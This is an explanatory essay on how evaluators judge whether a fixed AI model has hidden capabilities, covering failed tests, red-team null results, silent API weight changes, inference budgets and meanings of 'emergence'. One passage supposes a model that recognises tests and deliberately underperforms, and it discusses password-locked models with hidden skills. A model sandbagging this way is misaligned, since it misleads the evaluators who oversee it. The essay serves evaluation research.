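| Assumption about the five failures | Chance that the model has the skill | Surprise on learning that it does |
|---|---|---|
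| Every miss is independent | 0.4% | 7.8 bits |
| Half of the misses have a common cause | 7.9% | 3.7 bits |
| All of the misses have a common cause | 14.6% | 2.8 bits |

If half of the misses are shared, another five hundred failures on tests of the same kind would leave the probability that the model has the skill at 7.9%. A different kind of test helps much more. Even if Ben is right that all five tests share a blind spot, one more failure on a test that lacks it, but has the same 60% chance of revealing the skill, would lower his probability from 14.6% to 6.4%.

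Independence is hard to get, even when people work separately. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a missile-defense program from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

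Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a less encouraging comparison of twelve models on 224 problems, in which a vote among five programs gave less than half the benefit it would have given if the programs had failed independently. These experiments are about writing programs, so their numbers don't apply to evaluators looking for a model's hidden skills. But evaluators probably share mistakes for the same reason, since they also work from shared instructions, read the same papers and copy each other's prompts.

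A test set can cause everyone who uses it to miss the same problems. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that safety benchmarks cover a list of harms that developers fixed in advance, so even a thorough attacker who stays within the list can't find a harm missing from it. In one current open-weight model, Gaikwad found that non-English prompts produced harms that English benchmarks had missed, and adding many more testers working in English would have done little to reveal them.

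GPT-3's multiplication is a similar case. A hundred people who asked it only for the product would have learned little more than one person would, because none of them would have had it write out the intermediate steps.

### What a failed test is worth

Ana and Ben both relied on the figure of 60%, and real evaluators seldom know what theirs should be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out what they would need to know. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do.)

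Kaur starts with the harm rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful output from the model. This rate depends on the model, but also on the elicitation procedure, the rule for scoring an output as harmful, the kind of misuse the testers have in mind, and how they choose and count their attempts. For example, a judge who counts borderline answers as harmful will report a higher rate for the same model than one who doesn't. Safety reports still often treat the rate as a property of the model alone.

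The value of a null result, meaning a test that finds nothing, depends on two probabilities. Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that the procedure elicits harm from a model whose risk is elevated, and *q*₀ for the chance that it does so from a model whose risk is acceptable. After *n* independent null results, the odds that the model is the risky kind change by a factor of

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

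Ana's example fits this formula, with "has the skill" in place of "risky". Her *q*₁ is 0.6 and her *q*₀ is 0, so each independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.4. Odds of 3 to 7 become 1.2 to 7, or 15%, as before.

The formula shows why a high success rate doesn't make a good test. If a procedure gets harmful outputs from 90% of risky models and 90% of acceptable ones, the factor is 1, and a null result doesn't help tell them apart. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a single null result divides the odds that the model is risky by 9. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match this if a risky model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000.

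Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that misbehaves on 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers, but a model that misbehaves on 0.1% would have a 59% chance. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a 1% rate but only weak evidence against a 0.1% rate. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks from critics who call them nearly worthless, and the defense is fair for common harms. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, keeping the chance of missing it below 5% would take about 30,000 prompts.

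All of these figures assume independent trials, which are easy to overcount. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's sense. To run a second, somebody would have to start again without knowing what happened in the first. Benchmark prompts aren't fully independent either, because people often write many of them from one template. If they come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to about 150 independent trials.

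Kaur also considers whether a model can produce a harmful output under *any* procedure, which is close to asking whether it has a latent capability. One success that others can reproduce nearly settles that question. Kaur holds that a null result is barely evidence on it, however many prompts the testers use, because the output would hardly ever appear even if the model could produce it. That is right when the procedure is bad at bringing out the skill, but it would be wrong for Ana if her 60% were accurate and her tests were independent.

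Evaluators can estimate *q*₁ by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the skill. If the procedure finds nothing there, its failure on a new model means little. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained could serve this purpose. A test that revealed the hidden skill in six out of ten of them would give Ana her 60% estimate, though that would be too high for the new model if naturally hidden skills are harder to bring out. A failed test would also be weaker evidence than the reference results suggest if the new model can tell a test from ordinary use and deliberately underperforms.

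### When the weights may have changed

The argument so far assumes that the model Ana tested and the one the user prompted a year later have the same weights. People who use a model on a company's servers usually can't check this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect changes from outside, by requesting a single token every hour and recording the probabilities the model gives. The researchers did this for more than four months at 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve models. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of those they tracked.

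Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. Different probabilities don't prove that the weights are different, since a company may have changed the software or stored the same weights less precisely to save memory. When the researchers asked two of the companies, neither would share details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the version in a company's compliance documents may not be the version its customers use, so published test results may describe a different model.

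It is also easy to mistake a change in the software around a model for a change in the model itself. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks, correctly, that its answers had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the products built around the model. The weights were not affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

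If the weights did change, the claim about surprise doesn't apply. Running the new prompt on a saved copy of the original weights tests whether a new skill was there before. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do that, but only the company can do it with a closed model, so an outsider who says that a closed model "could do it all along" is often guessing.

### When the same weights become cheaper to use

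Even with a saved copy of a model, what people can get from it depends on their budget. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes everything a system could do with its information and tools from what it can do within a fixed budget. If the model becomes cheaper to run, it may be able to do more within the same budget, even though the full range of what it could do hasn't changed.

Prices can fall quickly after a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of its three GPT-5.6 models, by about 80% three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A million output tokens now cost $1.20, so $100 bought about 83 million tokens instead of about 17 million. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits improvements in both the models and the systems that run them, so it is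 unclear whether Luna's weights stayed the same. But some of the savings didn't depend on new weights. OpenAI says that rewriting low-level software helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three models, by 20%.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a larger figure, reporting that the price per token for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. This figure can compare different models that reach that level, so it doesn't show how fast the price of a single model falls.

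AI models can score higher when evaluators let them use more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million increased the average by 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

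The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it, so the feedback accounted for part of the improvement. Even a gain of 8.3 points would surprise an evaluator who had stopped at 64,000 tokens.

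Whether falling costs refute the claim depends on whether people state the budget in tokens or dollars. The best score a fixed model can reach within 10 million tokens doesn't depend on the price of a token, but the best score it can reach for $100 can rise after release as tokens get cheaper, without any change to the weights. Users don't learn anything about the model when a price cut lets them afford five times as many attempts. An evaluator who didn't predict the higher score was wrong about future prices, and more tests wouldn't have corrected that.

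### Techniques that nobody had invented

New techniques are a harder problem for the claim that surprise reflects what evaluators knew. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists "capability overhang", its term for abilities that a model has but researchers don't know about, as one limitation of testing. Another is that a model may use other models, released later, as tools. Trying more prompts can reveal an overlooked capability, but evaluators can't test a model with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

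Some new tools add an ability the system lacked. Suppose a system has to say whether two coins landed the same way up but can see only one of them. It will be right half the time, however long it reasons. With a camera that shows the other coin, it can be right every time. In Liu's terms, the camera enlarges what the system could do, while extra reasoning only uses more of what was already there. Without the camera, the system could not compare the coins, and its latent score was never above 50%.

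The difficult cases are techniques that don't supply the skill but took real work to invent, such as a scaffold that keeps a model's notes. A defender of the claim can say that a scaffold is only program text, which anyone could have written on the day of release, so the procedure was in *A* from the start. That is true in the sense that a proof exists before any mathematician finds it. But publishing the scaffold also changes what other people can do with the model, so more than knowledge changed. The latent score stayed the same because its definition includes procedures that nobody could yet have run in practice.

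An evaluator may not know how a model would do under existing techniques and, separately, may not know which techniques people will invent. Suppose that of 1,000 models like Ana's, 200 have the skill and would show it under some existing technique, 100 have it but would show it only under a technique that nobody has invented, and 700 lack it. Her test reveals the skill in 90% of the 200 and none of the 100, so it finds 180 of the 300 capable models, which is the same 60%.

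After one failure, 20 of the 200 remain, along with the 100 and the 700, so the probability that Ana's model has the skill is 120/820, the same 15% as before. After five otherwise independent failures, almost none of the 200 remain. Ana can be nearly certain that existing techniques won't bring out the skill, but the probability that the model has it is still 100/800, or 12.5%. If somebody then invents the right technique, the discovery carries 3 bits of surprise. No test Ana could have run would have lowered the 12.5%, because her uncertainty is now about what other people will invent.

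She can still make a forecast. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues predicted that people would keep finding cheap ways to improve existing models, because earlier techniques had often led to better versions and had worked well in combination. They also wrote that the total improvement these techniques could provide was unclear. Little evidence therefore supports a figure like Ana's 100 in 1,000. But an evaluator who treats five failures as proof that the skill is absent sets that figure to zero, which is a much stronger assumption.

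The claim that only evaluators' knowledge changed is almost entirely true of text-davinci-002, where the discovery took five extra words in the prompt. When a discovery had to wait for a new scaffold or a lower price, the weights hadn't changed, but the users' circumstances had. The surprise still depends on what evaluators expected, but part of their mistake was in forecasting inventions and prices.

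## What "emergence" means and whether late discoveries count as it

Philosophers, physicists and machine-learning researchers use the word "emergence" differently, and a capability discovered late in a fixed model is emergent in some of their senses but not in others. Whether GPT-3's ability to build websites, which a user revealed in a tweet, counts as emergent therefore depends on which sense is meant.

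### Wholes that are hard to read off their parts

In the oldest sense of the word, an emergent feature of a whole depends on the parts but follows patterns of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends on the dust and debris it is made of, although someone can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. The physicist Philip Anderson made the idea famous in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different".

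Neural networks fit this description easily. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, discusses a network that recognizes cats. Each artificial neuron only adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result, and none recognizes a cat. The ability is spread across the weights, so Havlík calls it an emergent property of the whole network.

By this standard, every skill of a language model is emergent, including the ones its developer listed on the day of release, and so is the behavior of ordinary software. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that all engineered systems have to work at a level where most microscopic details don't matter. People can use a spreadsheet, for example, without knowing the voltages in the chip. GPT-3's ability to build websites was emergent in this sense, but no more so than its ability to spell. It became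 emergent during training, when the weights took on their final values, rather than when someone tweeted about it.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Machine-learning researchers usually use "emergence" in a narrower sense. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt defined it in 2022 as a change in quantity that leads to a change in kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied this definition to model size, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. As model size increases, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then climb steeply.

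Three-digit addition is a well-known case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A straight line through the first two results, with model size on the usual logarithmic scale, would have predicted about 32% for the largest model.

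This definition compares different models, whereas a late discovery is a change in what people know about one model. When the step-by-step prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on word problems, the model's size didn't change. A late discovery is therefore not scale emergence, though it can be evidence of it.

### Whether the jumps are real

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p*ᴸ. Suppose that five models (with invented scores) add numbers whose sums have five digits:

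| Parameters | Digits right | Average wrong digits per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 15% | 4.25 | 0.008% |
| 1 billion | 35% | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 10 billion | 55% | 2.25 | 5% |
| 100 billion | 75% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 1,000 billion | 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

Errors fall steadily, by exactly one per answer from each model to the next. But the share of answers that are entirely correct stays near zero for the first three models and then climbs steeply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the model with 1 billion parameters would have about a 59% chance of getting none right, so its slight ability would probably go undetected.

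Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-3 models of several sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The jump appeared when they scored whole answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

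Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that the graph showing smooth improvement on whole answers has a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks small. Both objections are fair. Some of the invented models above would be far more useful to an accountant than others, whatever their digit scores. Still, somebody who had tracked the digit scores could have predicted the jump in correct whole answers.

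Later studies have found jumps that don't depend on an all-or-nothing score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports how models scored at many points during training on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Performance stayed flat until the models' prediction error on ordinary text fell below a certain level, and then improved. This happened even when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount.

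In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute some jumps in capability to random variation between training runs. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that did well. The share that did well rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size, as is usual, may therefore see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on which group each model falls into. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

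If models with the same size and training data can differ this much, an evaluator can't safely infer what one model can do from tests on another. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model either firmly knows a concept or firmly doesn't. This fits the thesis that a released model's abilities are settled before anyone tests them, although most of the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks.

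In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and examined ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. The model learned to do this in every run at the two largest sizes, but never learned it in some runs at smaller sizes. The probability of the correct next number stayed tiny for most of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

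At the same point, parts of the model called attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the relevant numbers. The researchers copied these attention patterns from the version saved just after the leap into the version saved just before it. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The leap is hard to attribute to the scoring rule, since the model's internal workings had also changed abruptly.

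Other evidence points towards gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Averaging over so many models could hide jumps in individual families, especially if Zhao and colleagues are right that the jumps come at different model sizes in different runs.

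*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. As of November 2026, it was still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. Both sides of this dispute are studying how abilities get into the weights. That process is over in a released model, so a late discovery is not a case of scale emergence, whichever side is right.

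### Emergence as a gap in someone's knowledge

A third tradition defines emergence in relation to what people know, which seems to fit late discoveries much better. In *The Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that emergence is "indicative of the scope of our knowledge at a given time" rather than a trait of the phenomenon itself.

Their definition depends on a theory *T*, a way of dividing an object into parts, and a class *G* of attributes those parts can have. A feature of the object is emergent relative to all three if nobody can use *T* to deduce it from a full description of the parts in terms of *G*. For example, the volume of a brick wall follows from the volumes of its bricks but not from the volumes of its molecules. And if *G* included "forms a transparent liquid when combined with oxygen", the transparency of water would follow trivially from the attributes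 of hydrogen.

Whether a phenomenon counts as emergent depends mostly on the theory people have. If somebody connects copper to zinc with a wire and dips both in sulfuric acid, a current flows. People who know all about copper, zinc and acid but have no laws about batteries can't predict the current, so it is emergent for them until they learn those laws. Hempel and Oppenheim used the element germanium to rebut the idea that some things are unpredictable until somebody has observed them. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted its existence and several of its properties in 1871, and chemists didn't find it until 1886.

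For text-davinci-002, the parts could be the artificial neurons and *G* their weights and connections. If *T* is the arithmetic for running the network, then anyone with the weights, the step-by-step prompt and an enormous amount of time could have worked out the answers by hand. OpenAI had all the facts and laws this calculation needed, but nobody had done it for that prompt. The ability was therefore never emergent relative to the arithmetic, though it was emergent relative to the rules of thumb that evaluators actually used, such as expecting a model that fails with a plain question to fail with other wordings too.

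Even on this definition, the ability didn't emerge when somebody discovered it. Relative to the evaluators' rules of thumb, it was emergent before anyone found it, and it would stay emergent until they had a theory that predicted it. Discovering the ability doesn't provide that theory, just as seeing the current flow doesn't give anyone a theory of batteries. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that what is emergent today "may lose its emergent status tomorrow", so on their view progress in knowledge removes emergence.

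The biologist Peter Cariani's account more closely matches how people talk about late discoveries. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, reports that Cariani described emergence as a physical system's deviation from an observer's model of it, where "model" means the observer's picture of the system, not an AI model. The websites GPT-3 produced didn't fit its developers' picture of what it could do, so they were emergent for the developers, though they would not have been for the user who expected them.

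Cariani's account has the awkward consequence that doing worse than expected also counts as emergence, because it also deviates from expectations. If a developer expects a model to handle Portuguese and it turns out to be hopeless at it, hardly anyone would call that an emergent ability. Late discoveries and disappointments both show that the observer's expectations were wrong.

Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, describe something very like a late discovery. A pedestrian in a European city may not notice that its layout is fractal, with similar patterns at different scales, but an aerial photograph reveals it. They distinguish such cases, where the structure "was potentially there before" somebody had the right tool to observe it, from cases where a structure forms over time. A better prompt is like the aerial photograph, because the model's responses to it were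 fixed before anyone tried it.

They treat both kinds of case as something that happens to the observer, and conclude that nothing would emerge without human observers. This goes too far. Training an AI model further changes it, as a new district changes a city, whereas trying another prompt leaves it unchanged, as a photograph leaves the city. A useful vocabulary should distinguish the two.

### The surprise test and simulated birds

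Ronald and colleagues offered a practical test for artificial life, a field in which researchers build simulated creatures and see what they do. They were worried that colleagues called anything unexpected "emergent" and then stopped looking for an explanation. Their test has three conditions:

- **Design:** the designer has described the system in terms of simple local interactions.
- **Observation:** an observer who fully understands the design describes the system's overall behavior in different terms.
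- **Surprise:** the observer can't easily see how the interactions cause the behavior.

They applied the test to four systems. Simulated wasps that place bricks according to the bricks around them pass, because they build nests strikingly like real ones. Langton's ant also passes. It moves around a grid of black and white squares, turning left on black and right on white, and changes the color of each square it lands on. After thousands of moves, it starts building an endless, regular "highway". A robot programmed to seek walls and avoid obstacles ends up following walls, but it fails the test because anyone who knows both rules can see why.

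The fourth system was a flock of simulated birds. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbors, steers in their average direction and moves towards their average position, and the flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and rejoins. Ronald and colleagues thought the flock had been a clear case of emergence when it appeared in 1987. They suggested that it might no longer pass their test, because by the time they wrote, computer animators used the technique so widely that it no longer surprised anyone.

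Step-by-step prompting has had a similar history. Its inventors could describe GPT-3's design as a network trained to predict text, and they described its behavior as solving a problem in stages. The connection between the two was far from obvious, so the ability would have passed the test in 2020. Current models solve problems in stages by default, and this surprises few users. If familiarity is enough to remove the label, GPT-3's ability stopped being emergent even though GPT-3 did not change.

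However, people got used to step-by-step reasoning before they had explained it. Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence is how hard it is for the observer to connect the design with the behavior, so the ability may still count as emergent. By that test, nearly everything else a language model does would count too, including what its developers noticed on the first day. The test measures how poorly people understand a system, and whether a discovery is late depends instead on when somebody happened to look.

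### Emergence as a feature of the system

Many philosophers have thought that emergence does not depend on observers. In 1925, C. D. Broad called a feature of a whole emergent if it "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. The same parts in the same arrangement still always produce the feature. Broad thought the limit on prediction came from nature and would remain however much people learned.

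Hempel and Oppenheim disliked this view partly because they thought it encouraged scientists to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view began to lose popularity soon after Broad wrote, when quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry started to connect levels of nature that had seemed separate. This is a reason to be wary of claims that nobody could ever deduce something, though it doesn't refute Broad's idea.

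A language model seems to fail Broad's test. Its parts do simple arithmetic, and anyone who knows the weights and how the parts are connected can in theory calculate every output. Havlík nevertheless argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in an objective sense, and that disputes about metrics miss this. Havlík compares networks to the weather, where tiny differences can have huge effects, and cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter training as much as choosing new starting weights for the whole network. But Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, and says that predicting when an ability will appear is *practically* impossible. Practical impossibility depends on who is predicting and what tools they have, so this sense of emergence is closer to Hempel and Oppenheim's than to Broad's.

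Krakauer and colleagues set stricter criteria. In their view, a system shows emergence when it reorganizes in a way that allows a new, simpler description that is enough to predict what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find a comparably simple mechanism inside the network and show that it explains the ability without reference to individual weights.

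They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. Adding more components produces a new organization with a simpler description.
2. The system goes through a rapid change, like a phase transition, into such an organization.
3. The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. It finds a small set of building blocks with which it can encode regularities.
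5. What it acquires in one task helps it with different tasks.

Neither surprise nor a sudden rise in scores is enough to show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that fails completely until the programmer adds the last loop, then works perfectly. They don't count this as emergence. They are especially cautious about systems that learn from rich data, because training adjusts every part individually and may have built in the ability. They do count flocking as emergent, even though animators have got used to it, because a simple description of the flock explains how it avoids obstacles.

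One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard even this case as uncertain, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Berti and colleagues, who adopt the same standard, say that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against it.

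The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are better evidence, because transferring the patterns also transferred the ability. But continuing a repeated sequence is very different from solving word problems, and nobody has identified an equally simple mechanism for everything text-davinci-002 does when it works in steps.

On these criteria, the date a capability is discovered has no bearing on whether it is emergent. If the network reorganized, it did so during training, as the Pythia models did. Someone who shares Gwern's view that the real model is the set of temporary numbers computed from a prompt could reply that a new prompt creates a new organization, but the same prompt would have created the same organization on the day of release.

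### When a late discovery uncovers a jump with scale

The step-by-step prompt is the hardest case for separating late discovery from scale emergence. Wei and colleagues count a prompting technique as emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until models reach a certain size. In Google's LaMDA models, examples with written-out reasoning worked better than ordinary examples on math word problems only once the models reached about 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also list the instruction to think step by step, given without examples, as emergent at 175 billion parameters in GPT-3.

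The same two fixed models can therefore look fairly similar or very different, depending on the prompt. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 was about 13 percentage points ahead of the smaller text-curie-001 with a plain question, and about 75 points ahead when the step-by-step sentence was added. When people found the prompt, they learned what the larger model could do and that it differed from the smaller one far more than ordinary tests had shown.

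This is possible because graphs of emergent abilities usually show scores under one standard procedure. Scale emergence in the latent sense would be a sharp rise, from one model size to the next, in the best score obtainable with *any* admissible procedure. A standard prompt can hide such a rise, as the plain question did.

A standard prompt can also make an ability seem to emerge in larger models when smaller ones already have it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that fine-tuning can unlock capabilities that smaller models have but can't use. If so, some jumps show only the size at which an ability becomes easy to elicit. But fine-tuning may have taught the smaller models part of the skill. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sensibly treats a claim of emergence as stronger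 if it survives a change of prompt as well as a change of metric.

Whether an ability jumped with scale and when people noticed it are therefore separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | People noticed at once | People noticed late |
|---|---|---|
| **The ability seems to have jumped with scale** | Answering MMLU questions: models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but Gopher (280 billion) and Chinchilla (70 billion) did much better when their developers introduced them | Solving word problems in steps: the prompt helped text-davinci-002 but not text-curie-001, and plain questions had hidden most of the difference |
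| **The ability seems to have improved smoothly with scale** | Answering trivia questions: GPT-3 set a record on the TriviaQA test at its introduction, and scores rose steadily with size | Adding four-digit numbers, badly: smaller GPT-3 models were slightly better than chance, which Schaeffer and colleagues found by asking more questions |

Wei and colleagues would call performance on MMLU and step-by-step working emergent, but not performance on trivia, where scores rose predictably. By Cariani's definition, step-by-step working and the small models' addition would be emergent, because both departed from what testers expected. Of these, only step-by-step working is emergent in both senses, which may be why people confuse the two senses so easily.

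Some of these examples could be reclassified as late discoveries. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU largely to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. In one experiment, they reset the last layers of an open model with 500 million parameters in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, one group of versions scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce valid answers. A small model that fails in this way might still have learned some of the answers. If a better procedure brought them out, the ability MMLU tests would turn out to have improved more smoothly than people had thought, and they would have noticed it late.

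In Gwern's toy model of step-by-step working, a five-step word problem behaves like a five-digit sum, so steady progress on single steps could also produce a leap in right answers. Wei and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain why the quality of the steps themselves rises above chance.

There may also be a prompt that would help text-curie-001 that nobody has found. Wei and colleagues expect thresholds to fall. They give the example of following instructions, which seemed to need a model with 68 billion parameters until other researchers got similar behavior from one with 11 billion. The 11-billion-parameter model had a different architecture, so the result doesn't show that the first team's smaller models had the ability.

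## Whether the word "emergence" confuses the argument from unpredictable danger

One common argument for caution about AI starts from how often its capabilities have surprised people. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a short version: if nobody can predict which abilities larger models will develop, those models could acquire dangerous ones "without warning". Written out in full, the argument is:

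1. AI capabilities emerge unpredictably.
2. If nobody can predict a capability, nobody can rule it out beforehand.
3. Some such capabilities are dangerous.
4. So AI may become dangerous without warning.

"Emerge" could refer to scale emergence, a jump in capability between smaller and larger models, or to elicitation surprise, the late discovery of something a fixed model could already do. The meanings of "beforehand" and "become dangerous" depend on which sense is intended.

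| Step | With scale emergence | With elicitation surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some abilities are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, and nobody can foresee them from the smaller models' results | People sometimes find, after testing or release, that a fixed model can do more than anyone had seen it do |
| 2 | Nobody can rule out such an ability before training a larger model | Nobody can rule out such an ability by testing a model before its release |
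| 3 | Some of the abilities that jump are dangerous | Some of the abilities that people find late are dangerous |
| 4 | The next model somebody trains may be dangerous even if smaller ones were not | A model already in use may turn out to be dangerous even if it passed its tests |

Both versions are reasonable arguments, but they need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

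### Models that nobody has trained yet

The version about scale depends on abilities that jump from one model size to the next. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give an example from programming in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. As Google's models grew a hundredfold, the share of their programs that solved a given problem hardly rose. It then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change suddenly while the average over many tasks improves steadily.

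Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, makes the same contrast in his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He says that researchers could predict GPT-4's prediction error on some tests from models trained with about a thousandth of the computation, but that other behaviors are unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation.

Forecasters have also underestimated language models. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes a competition in the summer of 2021 that offered cash prizes for predicting the best scores language models would reach on two tasks. A year later, the models had substantially exceeded what the forecasters expected for 2024. Forecasters did much better in the next round, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research center. However, either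 a better prompt or a larger model can raise the best score on a test, so the 2021 error doesn't show which kind of improvement the forecasters failed to anticipate.

These examples don't show that any of the abilities that jump are dangerous, and Ganguli and colleagues call their own "relatively anodyne". Stronger evidence came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, the model produced 181 working exploits (attacks that use a flaw) from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had produced two. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call this ability "a step-change over previous frontier models". Britain's AI Security Institute also found a step up, but "in a landscape where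 cyber performance was already rapidly improving".

The increase from 2 to 181 exploits could have come from steady progress on each step, as with five-digit sums, rather than from an abrupt change inside the model. If an exploit took ten steps, raising the success rate on each from 60% to 95% would make a working exploit about a hundred times as likely. The two models may also differ in more than size. But the exploits are just as dangerous if the underlying progress was gradual, and an evaluator who had tracked only finished exploits would have had little warning.

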